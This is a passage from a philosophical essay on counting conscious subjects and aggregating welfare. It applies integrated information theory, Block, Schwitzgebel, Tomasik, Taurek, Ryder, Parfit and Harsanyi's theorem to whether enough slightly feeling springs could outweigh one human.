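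Computers have a similar problem, which is worse in one way because half a computer can sometimes run the whole program, while half a spring has less of some physical quantities. The slicing problem is a thought experiment about a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In one type of gate, two streams collide and drop into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past the cup, so water comes out only if both inputs are on. Enough gates of a few such types can carry out any computation, given enough memory. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate, along the direction of flow. This produces two computers, each with half the water and each running the full program. Food colouring added to one side never reaches the other. Pressing the button again removes the sheet and merges the two computers.

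If the original program produced an experience, there are either two such experiences after the slice or still only one. If there are two, a sheet of plastic can double the amount of experience in the room, and more sheets could double it again. If there is only one, the two machines share an experience even if someone ships them to different continents. This second view also leaves open what happens when the machines begin to differ. A second subject might appear at the slightest difference or at some threshold, or the number might rise gradually from one to two through fractions.

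The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. If they shared a single experience, then in a universe big enough to contain copies of every possible brain state, hurting someone would add no pain, because a copy somewhere would be having the same pain anyway. He also thought that the number of identical experiences could be a fraction if a machine only partly duplicates its components or if its components are unreliable.

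The spring argument depends on Bostrom's answer that identical states are separate experiences. Step 5 is easiest to defend if the springs are identical, but if identical states amount to a single experience, 10¹⁵ springs contain no more feeling than one. A defender could stretch each spring by a slightly different distance, but it would be odd if differences too small to see raised the total from 10⁻¹⁵ of a human's feeling to all of it.

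Bostrom's argument is a good one, but combined with a purely functional definition of feeling, it makes feelings very easy to multiply. Each half of the cut spring still returns when pulled, just as each half of the water computer still runs the program. If returning when pulled is all that matters, the cut produces two full feelings, and someone could increase the total by cutting springs without adding any steel. Some critics of computational theories would tie experience to the energy of a physical field, so that each half has less experience than the whole. That avoids the doubling, but gives up the idea that function alone determines feeling.

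### One for the whole collection

William James gave the best-known argument against combining small feelings into one large one, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If a hundred feelings were shuffled and packed together as closely as possible, he wrote, each would remain the same feeling and include no awareness of the others. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group also appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The original hundred might trigger it by some law of nature, but it would not consist of them. James compared this to twelve people who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, where nobody thinks the whole sentence however close together they stand.

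Barnett's examples support James. There was something it was like to be Descartes writing the *Meditations*, and something it was like to be Hobbes fleeing the English Civil War, but it seems absurd to ask what it was like to be the pair. The same is true of larger groups. If everyone on Earth were in agony, it would still make no sense to say that the human population, as an additional being, was in bliss.

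James's argument shows that adding feelings doesn't produce a new subject. It leaves open whether a group can be a subject, because the group's feeling might depend on how its members are organised rather than on what they feel. Functionalists would expect this, and Ned Block designed his nation-sized brain to test their view. He imagined the government of China giving each of a billion people a two-way radio. Satellites display a letter that everyone can see, and each person follows one simple rule, such as sending a certain signal when the letter is G and a certain call comes in. Together, they carry out the functions of one human brain for an hour, connected by radio to an artificial body. If functionalism is true, there should be a mind during that hour with thoughts and pains like those of the person whose brain they are copying. Block found this absurd and took it as evidence against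 functionalism.

Even a functionalist who accepts that Block's nation has a mind has no reason to accept that a heap of springs has one. In the nation, what each person does depends on signals from others, so a change in one place alters what happens elsewhere. In a loose heap, someone can stretch one spring without affecting any other. A heap of N springs, each either stretched or slack, has 2ᴺ possible joint states. But the state in which springs 3, 8 and 40 are stretched has no effects beyond those of the three springs separately. The joint states therefore have no role of their own for a functional definition to pick out.

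Pushing the springs closer together wouldn't change the number of subjects. In a thought experiment that Barnett takes from the philosopher Peter Unger, surgeons separate a brain into individual neurons, each in its own container miles from the rest, and radio links replace the lost connections. Unger thinks the scattered neurons are not conscious, but a functionalist should disagree, since the organisation hasn't changed. The heap lacks connections between its springs, and such connections may be possible at a distance.

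### Integrated information and the conscious grid

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes a rule for counting subjects that doesn't depend on what they do. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start from properties that they think every experience has. One is unity, as when a person sees the left and right sides of a bedroom in a single experience. Another is definiteness, which means that an experience has borders. They conclude that, in physical terms, a subject is a set of parts whose causal power over itself is more integrated than that of any overlapping set. Two overlapping sets therefore can't both be subjects, a rule called exclusion.

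Under this rule a heap is not a subject. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch list heaps of sand and groups of individuals among things that aren't conscious. Tononi and Boly think that apples and tables are probably integrated to some extent but still don't exist "for themselves", and the same seems likely to be true of a single spring. But Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, take the theory to imply that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one subject at a time. Most of these subjects would be what supporters call "ontological dust", with almost no content. A heap of springs would then contain an enormous number of minute subjects, though there is no reason to expect one per spring.

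The theory's best-known difficulty concerns large, simple networks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, a blog post from 2014, set out a simplified version of its measure, Φ (phi). Take a system of n parts with a rule that determines each part's next state from the current states. Split the parts into two groups, A and B. Hold B at its actual state, set A at random, run the rule for one step, and measure in bits how uncertain the new state of B is. This is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B), and it is zero if A has no influence on B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

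Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A system is only as integrated as its weakest split, which is the one where Φ(A,B) divided by the size of the smaller group is lowest. Without the division, splitting off a single part would nearly always give the lowest value. The system's Φ is the undivided value of Φ(A,B) at the weakest split.

For example, suppose two lamps copy each other's state at each step. Setting the first at random makes the second uncertain by one bit, and vice versa, so Φ is 2. If neither lamp affects the other, Φ is 0. Loose springs don't affect each other either, so splitting them into any two groups leaves both behaving exactly as before. Φ is therefore 0 for ten springs and for 10¹⁵.

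Aaronson then described a simple system with a huge Φ. Each of its n parts holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number larger than n. At each step, the system treats these numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with its values at n different points, keeping only remainders after division by p. Every large group of new values depends heavily on every large group of old ones, so the system can't be split into weakly connected parts. CD and DVD players use closely related arithmetic to correct reading errors.

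In its plain form this system has no definite Φ, because every split ties for weakest, and the tied splits have very different values of Φ(A,B). Aaronson fixed this by having the system calculate only half of the values and record each of them twice. That gives a single weakest split, down the middle, with

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

Aaronson thought existing computers could easily reach an n of about 10¹⁴, and that Φ would then exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain. He was also worried that he had to reduce the amount of integration to get a well-defined, high score. He was confident that the parts need not all be connected to each other, and that networks of simple logic gates with only a few wires each could achieve much the same result.

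*Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson's follow-up post, describes Tononi's 14-page reply. Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. A two-input XOR gate turns on when exactly one of its inputs is on. Aaronson estimated the grid's Φ at about √n for n gates, because a cut across the middle of a square grid breaks about √n connections, whereas a cut through a single row breaks only one or two, however long the row is. Since √n has no upper limit, a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain. If a brain's Φ were 10¹⁴, the grid would need very roughly 10²⁸ gates to match it.

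Tononi defended this partly by pointing out that it was once common sense that the Sun went round the Earth. He argued that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts, such as that people remain conscious after losing the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons but few connections between its modules. Aaronson replied that people need clear cases to know what a theory is about. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, he argued, the thermometer is wrong. He also thought Tononi was inconsistent in treating the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as obvious and the grid's as an open question.

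Tononi has a partial answer to the charge of inconsistency. Patients without a cerebellum can say they are still conscious, which is evidence about where that consciousness is located, and there is no such evidence for a grid. But this answer works only for the theory as an account of which brain regions support the consciousness that people report. It doesn't justify extending the theory to things that can't report anything, as anyone counting springs would want to do.

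The contrast between a grid and a row also depends on which version of the theory one uses. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studied the current version, which calculates Φ quite differently. Mayeux arranged N gates in a ring, where each gate turns on if an odd number of three gates are on: itself and its next two neighbours. For any N of at least 8 that isn't a multiple of 3, he proved that the whole ring is more integrated than any part of it. By the theory's own rule the ring is therefore exactly one subject, not N of them. When all the gates are on, Φ is at least

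2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2⁻ᴺ/(2N) − 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. That is over 26 million for 20 gates and about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. These figures aren't comparable with Aaronson's, but they show how far the theory is from step 4 of the spring argument. Mayeux estimates that the true value grows roughly as 2 to the power N²/2. If so, rewiring two rings of 20 gates into one ring of 40 raises Φ to about the fourth power of what one small ring had, where addition would merely have doubled it.

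It isn't clear what a high Φ is an amount of. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that if a grid's Φ is ten times a person's, the theory implies that the grid has ten times the person's "amount" of consciousness. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* adds that this can't mean ten times as many experiences, or sounds that are ten times as loud. Barrett and colleagues think that high Φ should not be equated with more consciousness. A grid whose gates are all off stays off, so its experience never changes. According to the theory, that experience would be of empty space, without even the passage of time. They would describe a conscious system by several measures, such as its average Φ, how much its experience varies and how complex it is, and an inactive grid scores high only on the first. They also doubt that the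 theory can capture the capacity for suffering. For a hedonist, that capacity matters more than Φ, because an experience of empty space that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant adds nothing to welfare, however large the grid.

Some collections of springs do resemble a grid. In many mattresses, wires join each coil to its neighbours, so pressing one coil pulls on those around it. Whether the mattress counts as one subject would depend on whether the whole is more integrated than any of its parts, and nobody can currently calculate that. Barrett and colleagues note that the formulas apply only to separate units with a limited number of states, while the length of a spring varies continuously. The formulas also work only if the present state alone determines what is likely to happen next, which doesn't hold for every way of dividing up a real system. As a result, researchers have calculated Φ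 only for small artificial models, never for a brain or any other real object.

### One more than the number of springs

According to Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, exclusion implies that if the members of a workshop communicated so intensely that the group's Φ rose above that of each member, the group would become conscious and the members would stop being conscious. The alternative is to let the group and its members all be conscious. N members then make N + 1 subjects, and the extra subject corresponds to James's hundred-and-first feeling.

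Schwitzgebel argues for something like this in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, where materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. He imagines some aliens with colonies of insects in place of brains, and others that think with limbs that can detach and move about. If these aliens talked, planned and described their experiences as people do, most materialists would accept that they were conscious, so neither odd materials nor gaps between the parts can rule consciousness out. He then describes the United States in the same terms. Its members exchange vast amounts of information, and it guards its borders, takes in resources, responds to threats, and issues statements about itself and its plans. He thinks materialists have no good reason to accept that the aliens are conscious but deny that the country is; people just aren't used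 to thinking of a country as a single thing.

One could answer that the United States has conscious parts and the aliens don't. Putnam responded similarly to the worry that a swarm of bees might happen to have the functional organisation of a human being. He proposed that nothing that can feel pain can have parts that also can. Barnett illustrates the appeal of this proposal with a swarm in the shape of a giant that destroys everything in its path. Someone deciding whether to fire missiles at it would consider the suffering of each bee, but not that of the swarm.

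Block's counterexample to Putnam's rule involves a region of space where tiny creatures fly ships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. A person who moved there and ate the local food would, after some years, consist entirely of these ships. Their brain would work as before and they would say that they felt fine, but by Putnam's rule they would have lost all feeling. Schwitzgebel similarly objects that rules against minds within minds look designed to avoid an unwelcome result, and that they make someone's consciousness depend on facts about very small things that don't affect how the person thinks or behaves. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, agrees that the people in Block's nation wouldn't stop being conscious just because they were also running a larger mind.

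These objections are strong, but they show only that having conscious parts doesn't prevent a whole from being conscious, not that every whole with conscious parts is conscious. Schwitzgebel's case for a conscious United States depends on what the country does as a whole, and a loose heap of springs does nothing as a whole. The heap therefore has at most N subjects, unless the springs contain smaller ones.

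Brains might also contain smaller subjects. The project that estimated welfare ranges for pigs, chickens and shrimps also examined the idea that parts of a brain have experiences that the person never notices and can't report. The argument for it is that some groups of neurons would be conscious if they worked in isolation, and that being part of a larger conscious system doesn't change that. If the number of hidden subjects is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has roughly 400 times as many as a chicken, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If all of these subjects are in pain whenever the whole animal is, a human's pain would involve about 400 times as much suffering as a comparable pain in a chicken.

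Someone doubtful about both premises might give each a probability of 0.2. If there is one subject per chicken-sized group of neurons when both are true, and only one subject per brain otherwise, the expected number in a human is

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

Some insects have only about 10,000 neurons, and a human brain could be divided into 8.6 million groups of that size. Even if we assign a probability of only 0.05 to each premise and to the claim that such small groups are enough for a subject of feeling, the expected number of subjects in one human is about 1,076.

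The researchers recommended against acting on this. Theories of consciousness are mostly based on what accompanies people's reports of experience, so they provide little evidence about parts that can't report anything. Functionalism doesn't help much either, because a fly-sized piece of human brain evolved to help run a human, not a fly, and is very unlikely to be organised like a fly's brain. They added that if humans have hidden subjects, chickens do too, and that any view that implies there are subjects in pieces of brain probably implies there are subjects in mites and ants. The main practical effect might therefore be to shift attention towards very small animals.

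The argument about organisation is convincing for rich definitions of feeling, but has no force for the thin one. If returning to rest is enough for feeling, matter doesn't need to be organised like a fly to feel. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, most of which would qualify, as the atoms in a steel spring do. If each atom felt 10⁻¹⁵ of what the person feels, the body would contain seven trillion times as much feeling as the person reports. A billion tonnes of steel springs would contain even more, because they have far more atoms. The comparison would depend mostly on weight, and the person's own feelings would hardly affect it.

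### One for every group of springs

If a spring, its two halves and its atoms can all be subjects, it is hard to know where to stop counting. The problem is most severe for Tomasik, who attributes some consciousness to every physical system. If Block's nation has a mind, does the nation minus one unimportant citizen have another, almost identical mind? If the United States is conscious, what about each state, city, street and family? Tomasik calls these questions silly, but he thinks they are unavoidable for anyone who tries to divide the world into separate minds.

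Counting every subset gives the largest number. N springs have 2ᴺ subsets, including the empty one, because each spring is either in or out. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the same method gives about 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ systems. Tomasik objects that no one could carry out such a sum, and that it includes things like half of his brain together with half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet.

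The spring argument depends heavily on the rule used to count subjects. Suppose every subject, whatever its size, feels 10⁻¹⁵ as much as the human does.

| What counts as a subject | Subjects in three springs | Springs needed to exceed one human |
|---|---|---|
| Each spring | 3 | 10¹⁵ + 1 |
| Each spring, and the whole collection | 4 | 10¹⁵ |
| Each unbroken run of springs in a chain | 6 | About 45 million |
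| Each subset except the empty one | 7 | 50 |

Adding a single subject for the whole collection barely changes the total, unless that subject feels much more than a spring does. If every subset is also a subject, a box of fifty springs counts for more than a person. The springs are the same in every row, so anyone who thinks the total is a fact about the world, rather than a result of how we count, needs to say which row is right.

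Tomasik considers several ways to reduce the number. One is to count only connected systems, which excludes the half-brains on opposite sides of the planet. But this still includes a person's body, the body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of the forehead, and countless other variations on the same individual. Ideally, these would all count as one, or the systems with irrelevant air would count for almost nothing, but counting only connected systems achieves neither.

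Counting only the smallest conscious systems would ignore the mind of Block's nation, which is different from the mind of any citizen. The smallest conscious systems might also be atoms, or something smaller, rather than people. Counting only the largest conscious system would ignore the citizens, and that system may be the whole universe, which would leave only one subject and no others to add.

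Tomasik also proposes writing down a template for each kind of experience, such as a particular sort of fear, and looking for the smallest systems that match it. This excludes the irrelevant air, because the body matches the template without it. He finds the idea fairly promising, but there may be astronomically many kinds of experience, and a short list of templates could leave out much that matters. The method also doesn't single out whole springs. If the template is "returns when pulled", half a spring matches it, and so does half of that half, down to a single bond between two atoms.

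One could also stop counting subjects and add up a physical quantity across the whole universe, such as the number of particles or the total kinetic energy. Cutting a spring would then not change the total, as was the case with stored energy. Tomasik objects that such totals have no obvious moral importance. Welfare seems to require someone who has the feelings or preferences, and he suspects that any theory based on welfare needs individuals.

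He keeps what he calls the standard, "hacky" approach because he has no better one. This means picking out the levels of organisation that seem important, dividing each level into the units that look most unified, weighting each unit by how sentient it appears, and adding them all up. He admits the result depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to count each lung or the pair, and hopes future generations will find something better. The approach is reasonable for animals, whose skins and nervous systems make the units fairly clear. For springs, it gives N subjects in a loose heap of N and perhaps N + 1 in a mattress, mainly because people already have words for springs and mattresses but not for a group of seventeen neighbouring coils.

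## If no one feels the total, does the total matter?

If a loose heap of springs contains many small subjects and no large one, nobody feels the total in step 6. Several writers think this fact alone defeats arguments from large totals. But it does so only if five people being in severe pain is no worse than one person being in severe pain. We can avoid that implication and still resist those arguments by accepting that more sufferers mean more suffering, but denying that we should always help the group with the larger total.

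### No one suffers the sum

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Problem of Pain* (1940), a Christian discussion of suffering, that no one feels the sum of several people's pain. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, one may say that the room contains 2x of pain, but nobody in it is suffering 2x. Lewis concluded that once someone suffers as much as one person can, the universe contains all the suffering it ever could, and a million more sufferers add nothing. By the same reasoning, 10¹⁵ equally stretched springs contain no more suffering than one.

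The philosopher John Taurek defended a similar view in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Six people will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" No one stands to lose more than one life. Taurek would perhaps flip a coin to give everyone an even chance. He thinks the same about pain, since no number of minor headaches in different people adds up to a migraine for anyone.

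The British psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined the word "speciesism", built a moral theory on this idea and called it painism. According to *Ryder's Painism and His Criticism of Utilitarianism* (Leuven and Višak, 2012), Ryder holds that pain is the only evil and that the individual who suffers most has priority. He adds up welfare within one individual but never across individuals, so a hundred individuals at welfare level x are worth x, not 100x. On his view, the pleasure of spectators at a cruel game can't justify the victim's agony, however many spectators there are. In *Painism Defended* (2015), Ryder also questions whether pleasures can make up for pains at all.

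A painist would give one human in pain priority over any number of springs, as long as no single subject among them suffers more than the human does. Whether that condition holds depends on how one counts subjects. If a mattress were one subject in greater pain than the person lying on it, a painist would give the mattress priority.

The animal advocate Matt Ball restated the view in a blog post, *I come not to praise Claude but to bury* (2025). He thinks hardly anyone else has noticed the problem, which Lewis had noticed 85 years earlier. Ball argues that suffering is by definition the state of an individual and so can't be summed, and that a quadrillion silkworms matter no more than one human's cluster headache. A quadrillion is 10¹⁵, the number of springs in the original example. On the median estimate of 0.002 for a silkworm's welfare range, that many silkworms have the combined range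 of two trillion people, about 250 times the world's population. Ball says it doesn't matter whether insects can suffer, so his conclusion depends entirely on the claim that suffering can't be summed.

Ball's inference is too quick. A person's age is also the state of an individual, yet four people aged 50 have lived 200 years between them, although none is 200. That sum is valid, though it has few uses.

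### Three ways to object to adding

The slogan "you can't add up suffering" can mean at least three things, and they stop the spring argument in different places.

| Claim | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| The feelings of different subjects have no sum | Step 4 |
| They have a sum, but it has no moral weight | The condition in step 7 |
| Gains to some don't make up for a loss to another | The inference from a larger total to whose interests win, in step 7 |

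If feelings have no sum, the springs have no total that could exceed the human's. The claim that feelings have no sum is about feelings, not ethics, and the difficulty of finding a scale on which feelings add gives it some support. Someone who thinks the sum exists but has no moral weight can accept steps 1 to 6 in full and treat the springs' total like the combined age of four people.

The remaining claim concerns what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone who has a tooth drilled today to avoid worse pain next month benefits from the drilling, but a patient whose tooth was drilled to spare another patient pain would not. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls complained that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person accepting some pain now to avoid more later. In a passage that Leuven and Višak quote, he says that each person has "an inviolability founded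 on justice", which the welfare of everyone else cannot override. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there are only individual people, with no larger social being for whose good they make sacrifices, and that using one person to benefit others does nothing for the person used.

Neither of them has to deny that a million pains are more pain than one, or even that they are a worse outcome. Their objection is clearest when someone proposes to hurt a human for the sake of springs. It is less clear what inviolability forbids when a rescuer has one dose of relief to give and isn't using anyone. Utilitarians, as Leuven and Višak point out, also agree that nobody can feel another's pain. They compare outcomes by how much welfare each contains, which doesn't require anyone to feel all of it.

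### Fifty headaches

Derek Parfit's reply to Taurek, *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), starts with a single life. A person might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine and involve more suffering, without meaning that the fifty headaches would feel like a migraine. If fifty people each had one such headache, the total suffering would be about the same as if one person had all fifty. Parfit thinks that "sum of suffering" has the same meaning in both cases, so anyone who understands it within one life understands it across several.

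Parfit also asks why Lewis required one person to feel the whole sum but didn't require them to feel it all at one time. A person who has fifty headaches, one after another, never feels them all at once. If a sum had to exist in one person at one moment, a year of agony would contain no more suffering than its worst instant. Parfit suspects that Lewis confused the factual claim that a million people's suffering is no more suffering than one person's with the moral claim that it is no greater an evil.

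A painist can answer that one person lives through all fifty headaches, remembering the last and dreading the next, while nobody lives through the headaches of fifty people. That difference is real, but it does little to block the spring argument, which can be rerun with minutes in place of springs. If Ryder adds up pain within an individual, he has to add up whatever a single spring feels over time. A spring that feels 10⁻¹⁵ of a human's pain and stays stretched for a little over 1.9 billion years suffers more in total than a human does in one minute. Adding up pains only when memory connects them would avoid this, but then the pains of a patient with severe amnesia wouldn't add up.

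Parfit mentions another way to stop the adding. Pain below some threshold could be bad for the sufferer without making the outcome worse, so the springs would contribute nothing, however many there were. He notes that philosophers can challenge this assumption, and refers to Jonathan Glover. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice one missing bean, but by the end every bowl is empty. This is a good objection to ignoring tiny harms that fall on the same person, but the harms in the spring argument fall on different subjects, so no single spring suffers a large harm.

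### One person against five

To test Taurek's view on equal pains, imagine a nurse with one dose of painkiller. It can stop an hour of severe pain either for David, who needs all of it, or for five other people, who need a fifth each. Tossing a coin relieves three people on average, whereas helping the larger group relieves five. Taurek would still toss the coin if the larger group had fifty people, even though this would relieve 25.5 people on average instead of fifty.

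One of Taurek's arguments is that David may keep the drug if it belongs to him, and that if David may save himself, anyone else may save him too. Parfit replies that David has a permission to favour himself, which other people don't share. He adds that Taurek's reasoning would permit too much. Most of us think that people may spare themselves a minor pain instead of relieving a stranger's agony. If everyone else may make the same choice on their behalf, nobody has to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Taurek's reasoning is therefore hard to use against the spring argument, because he can't say that the nurse ought to prioritise a great pain over a small one, even when there is only one of each.

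Taurek also argues that it is fair to toss a coin to decide whether to save David or the other five. If all six fund a rescue service that always saves the larger group, David is paying for something that will never help him. Parfit points out that the same complaint would justify tossing a coin between five lives and David's umbrella. He thinks it would be better for the five to pay David's share.

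*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants Taurek that the loss is no greater for anyone when more people suffer it, but asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. Those losses can count without being added up. Relieving only David is as good as relieving only Eve, one of the five, since their pains are equal. Relieving Eve and the four others is better than relieving Eve alone, because four more people gain and nobody loses. Relieving the five is therefore better than relieving David. Taurek could answer that relieving David and relieving Eve are not exactly equal in value but incomparable, so improving one outcome needn't make it better than the other. This is consistent, but it is a lot to believe just to avoid saying that five severe pains are worse than one.

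The argument about Eve fails if a spring takes her place, because relieving one spring is not as good as relieving David. So someone can think that numbers count among equals without having to accept that springs can outweigh a human. Limited aggregation develops this thought into a theory, on which small claims add up against a large one only if each is large enough in comparison with it. But Zhang (2024) writes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that theories based on individuals' claims still struggle to explain why numbers matter when one life competes with many, and that T. M. Scanlon's well-known tiebreaking argument has not persuaded critics.

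### A broken leg and a million broken arms

Leuven and Višak test Ryder's painism on a choice between sparing one person a broken leg and sparing a million people a broken arm each. If a broken leg is slightly worse, Ryder has to spare the person with the leg. If the leg scores 10 and each arm 9, he prevents 10 units of pain and allows 9 million. They also imagine a population whose lives are all roughly neutral. A brief, mild pain for one person would make everyone else's life blissful, but Ryder would have to leave things as they are.

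Who counts as the greatest sufferer also depends on the period considered. In an example of Parfit's, many people spent yesterday in agony while one other person, Z, had only minor pain. Today Z faces agony, and each of the others faces minor pain. Z will suffer most today, but over both days he will have suffered no more than the others, even if nobody helps him. Parfit thinks that past pain counts and that we should judge who is worst off by their whole lives. On this view, giving priority to the worst off would not always put humans ahead of springs. A cheerful person with a toothache has a better life than a spring that has been slightly unhappy ever since it was installed, so the spring would have priority. A painist can avoid this result by ignoring pleasures and comparing only pains.

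According to Parfit, someone who would still help Z rather than any number of others has two options. One is to agree with Taurek that pains in different lives have no combined moral weight. The other is to accept that the others' pains are together a worse outcome, but hold that Z can still have the most urgent claim to help. The second option is more plausible because it still lets a rescuer help a million people instead of one when each person's pain is equal.

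Suppose 1,000,001 people don't yet know which of them will be the one whose leg is at risk, and each is equally likely to be that person. If the rescuers plan to spare the leg, everyone faces a 99.9999 per cent chance of a broken arm. If they plan to spare the arms, everyone faces about a one in a million chance of a broken leg and will otherwise be unhurt. Sparing the arms gives every person a much better prospect. A painist still has to reject that plan, because whoever breaks a leg will suffer more than anyone with a broken arm.

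### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi used the idea of better prospects to argue for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem concerns a fixed, finite list of individuals and a set of prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. In its modern form, it has three main assumptions:

- For each individual, the ranking of prospects from better to worse for that individual obeys expected utility theory.
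- The overall ranking of prospects, from an impartial point of view, obeys it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is called the ex ante Pareto principle.

Expected utility theory requires that any two prospects can be compared, and that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both A and B must not change which is better. Finally, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough risk of C must be better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A must be worse than B. This last condition already rules out lexical superiority, so the theorem can't be used against someone who thinks that no relief for springs could justify even the slightest risk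 of human agony.

Given these assumptions, there are numbers such that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher expected value of

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the utility of the first individual and w₁ is that individual's weight, and so on down the list.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. To add some numbers, suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, so its utility for her is 0.6. By the same measure, a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob.

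The overall scale needs end points too. Let V be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Suppose that giving either person a banana and the other a coconut is as good as a 50 per cent chance of bananas for both and otherwise coconuts for both. Each person then has a weight of 0.5. If Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, only Ann's utility is above zero, and by the Pareto principle this outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

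To find the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann: apple. Bob: strawberry | Both: coconut |
| Opposite luck | Ann: apple. Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut. Bob: strawberry |

In both rows, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The two tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. Opposite luck has an expected value of ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.35, so shared luck must have the same expected value. Since its tails outcome is worth 0, its heads outcome must be worth 0.7, which is the weighted sum of the two utilities, 0.3 + 0.4.

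Nobody in the example has 0.7 of anything. V is a number that represents which prospects are better, so no one has to feel it, and Lewis's objection doesn't apply. Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject one of the assumptions behind it. An egalitarian might say that shared luck is fairer, because opposite luck always leaves one of the two with a coconut while the other does well. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects. In the case of the broken bones, though, rejecting that principle means choosing a plan that gives everybody a worse prospect.

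### Putting springs on the list

The theorem takes the list of individuals as given, whether that list includes only humans, humans and silkworms, or every spring in the world. It doesn't establish whether a spring has a good of its own, so it cannot by itself give springs any weight.

A spring on the list would also need a ranking of prospects, which is hard to determine. One prospect might be a guaranteed stretch of one centimetre, and another an even chance of no stretch or a stretch of two centimetres. If a stretched spring's discomfort is proportional to the force, the two prospects are equally bad. If it is proportional to the stored energy, which quadruples when the stretch doubles, the gamble is twice as bad. We can ask Ann which gambles she would accept, but a spring has no preferences about gambles.

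The total also depends on how much weight each individual gets. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only that prospects equally good for everyone are equally good overall, which permits weights of zero. A spring could be on the list and still count for nothing. The stronger Pareto principle gives everyone on the list a positive weight but doesn't fix its size. If each individual's utility runs from 0 to 1 and the human's weight is 1, a spring's weight could be 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻³⁰. The principle allows either weight, because it doesn't rank two prospects when one is better for the human and worse for the springs.

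Impartiality can narrow down the weights. If outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of welfare, then everyone's utility must lie on one scale. But we still need to know where a spring's best and worst states fall on that scale, which the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ was supposed to express. In his other well-known argument, Harsanyi considers what a rational observer would prefer given an equal chance of being anyone. With 10¹⁵ springs and one human, the observer would almost certainly be a spring, and would have to know what, if anything, it is like to be one.

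If springs are on the list, and each has the same positive weight however many others there are, then enough springs will outweigh the human. Harsanyi's assumptions would then establish step 5 and much of step 7. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for people who grant that springs have a little welfare but hope to avoid the conclusion by refusing to add welfare up.

### Utility and welfare

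The main objection to Harsanyi is that his utilities may not measure welfare. Expected utility theory derives them from the ranking of prospects, so Ann's 0.6 reflects which gambles are good for her. It doesn't follow that an apple gives her 60 per cent as much welfare as a banana. The economist Amartya Sen therefore denied that the theorem establishes utilitarianism and called it "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report. John Weymark later stated the objection formally. Weymark (2005) summarises it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* as the claim that expected utility theory supplies only an order, while utilitarianism needs meaningful differences between levels.

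Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which utility is the square root of welfare. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.5, whereas one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. Adding utilities favours the equal outcome, while adding welfare treats the two as tied. Harsanyi's assumptions permit both ways of valuing outcomes. Utilitarianism requires the further assumption that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected welfare is higher. That assumption would make an even chance of doubling or losing all one's welfare just as good as keeping what one has, which doesn't seem right at first sight.

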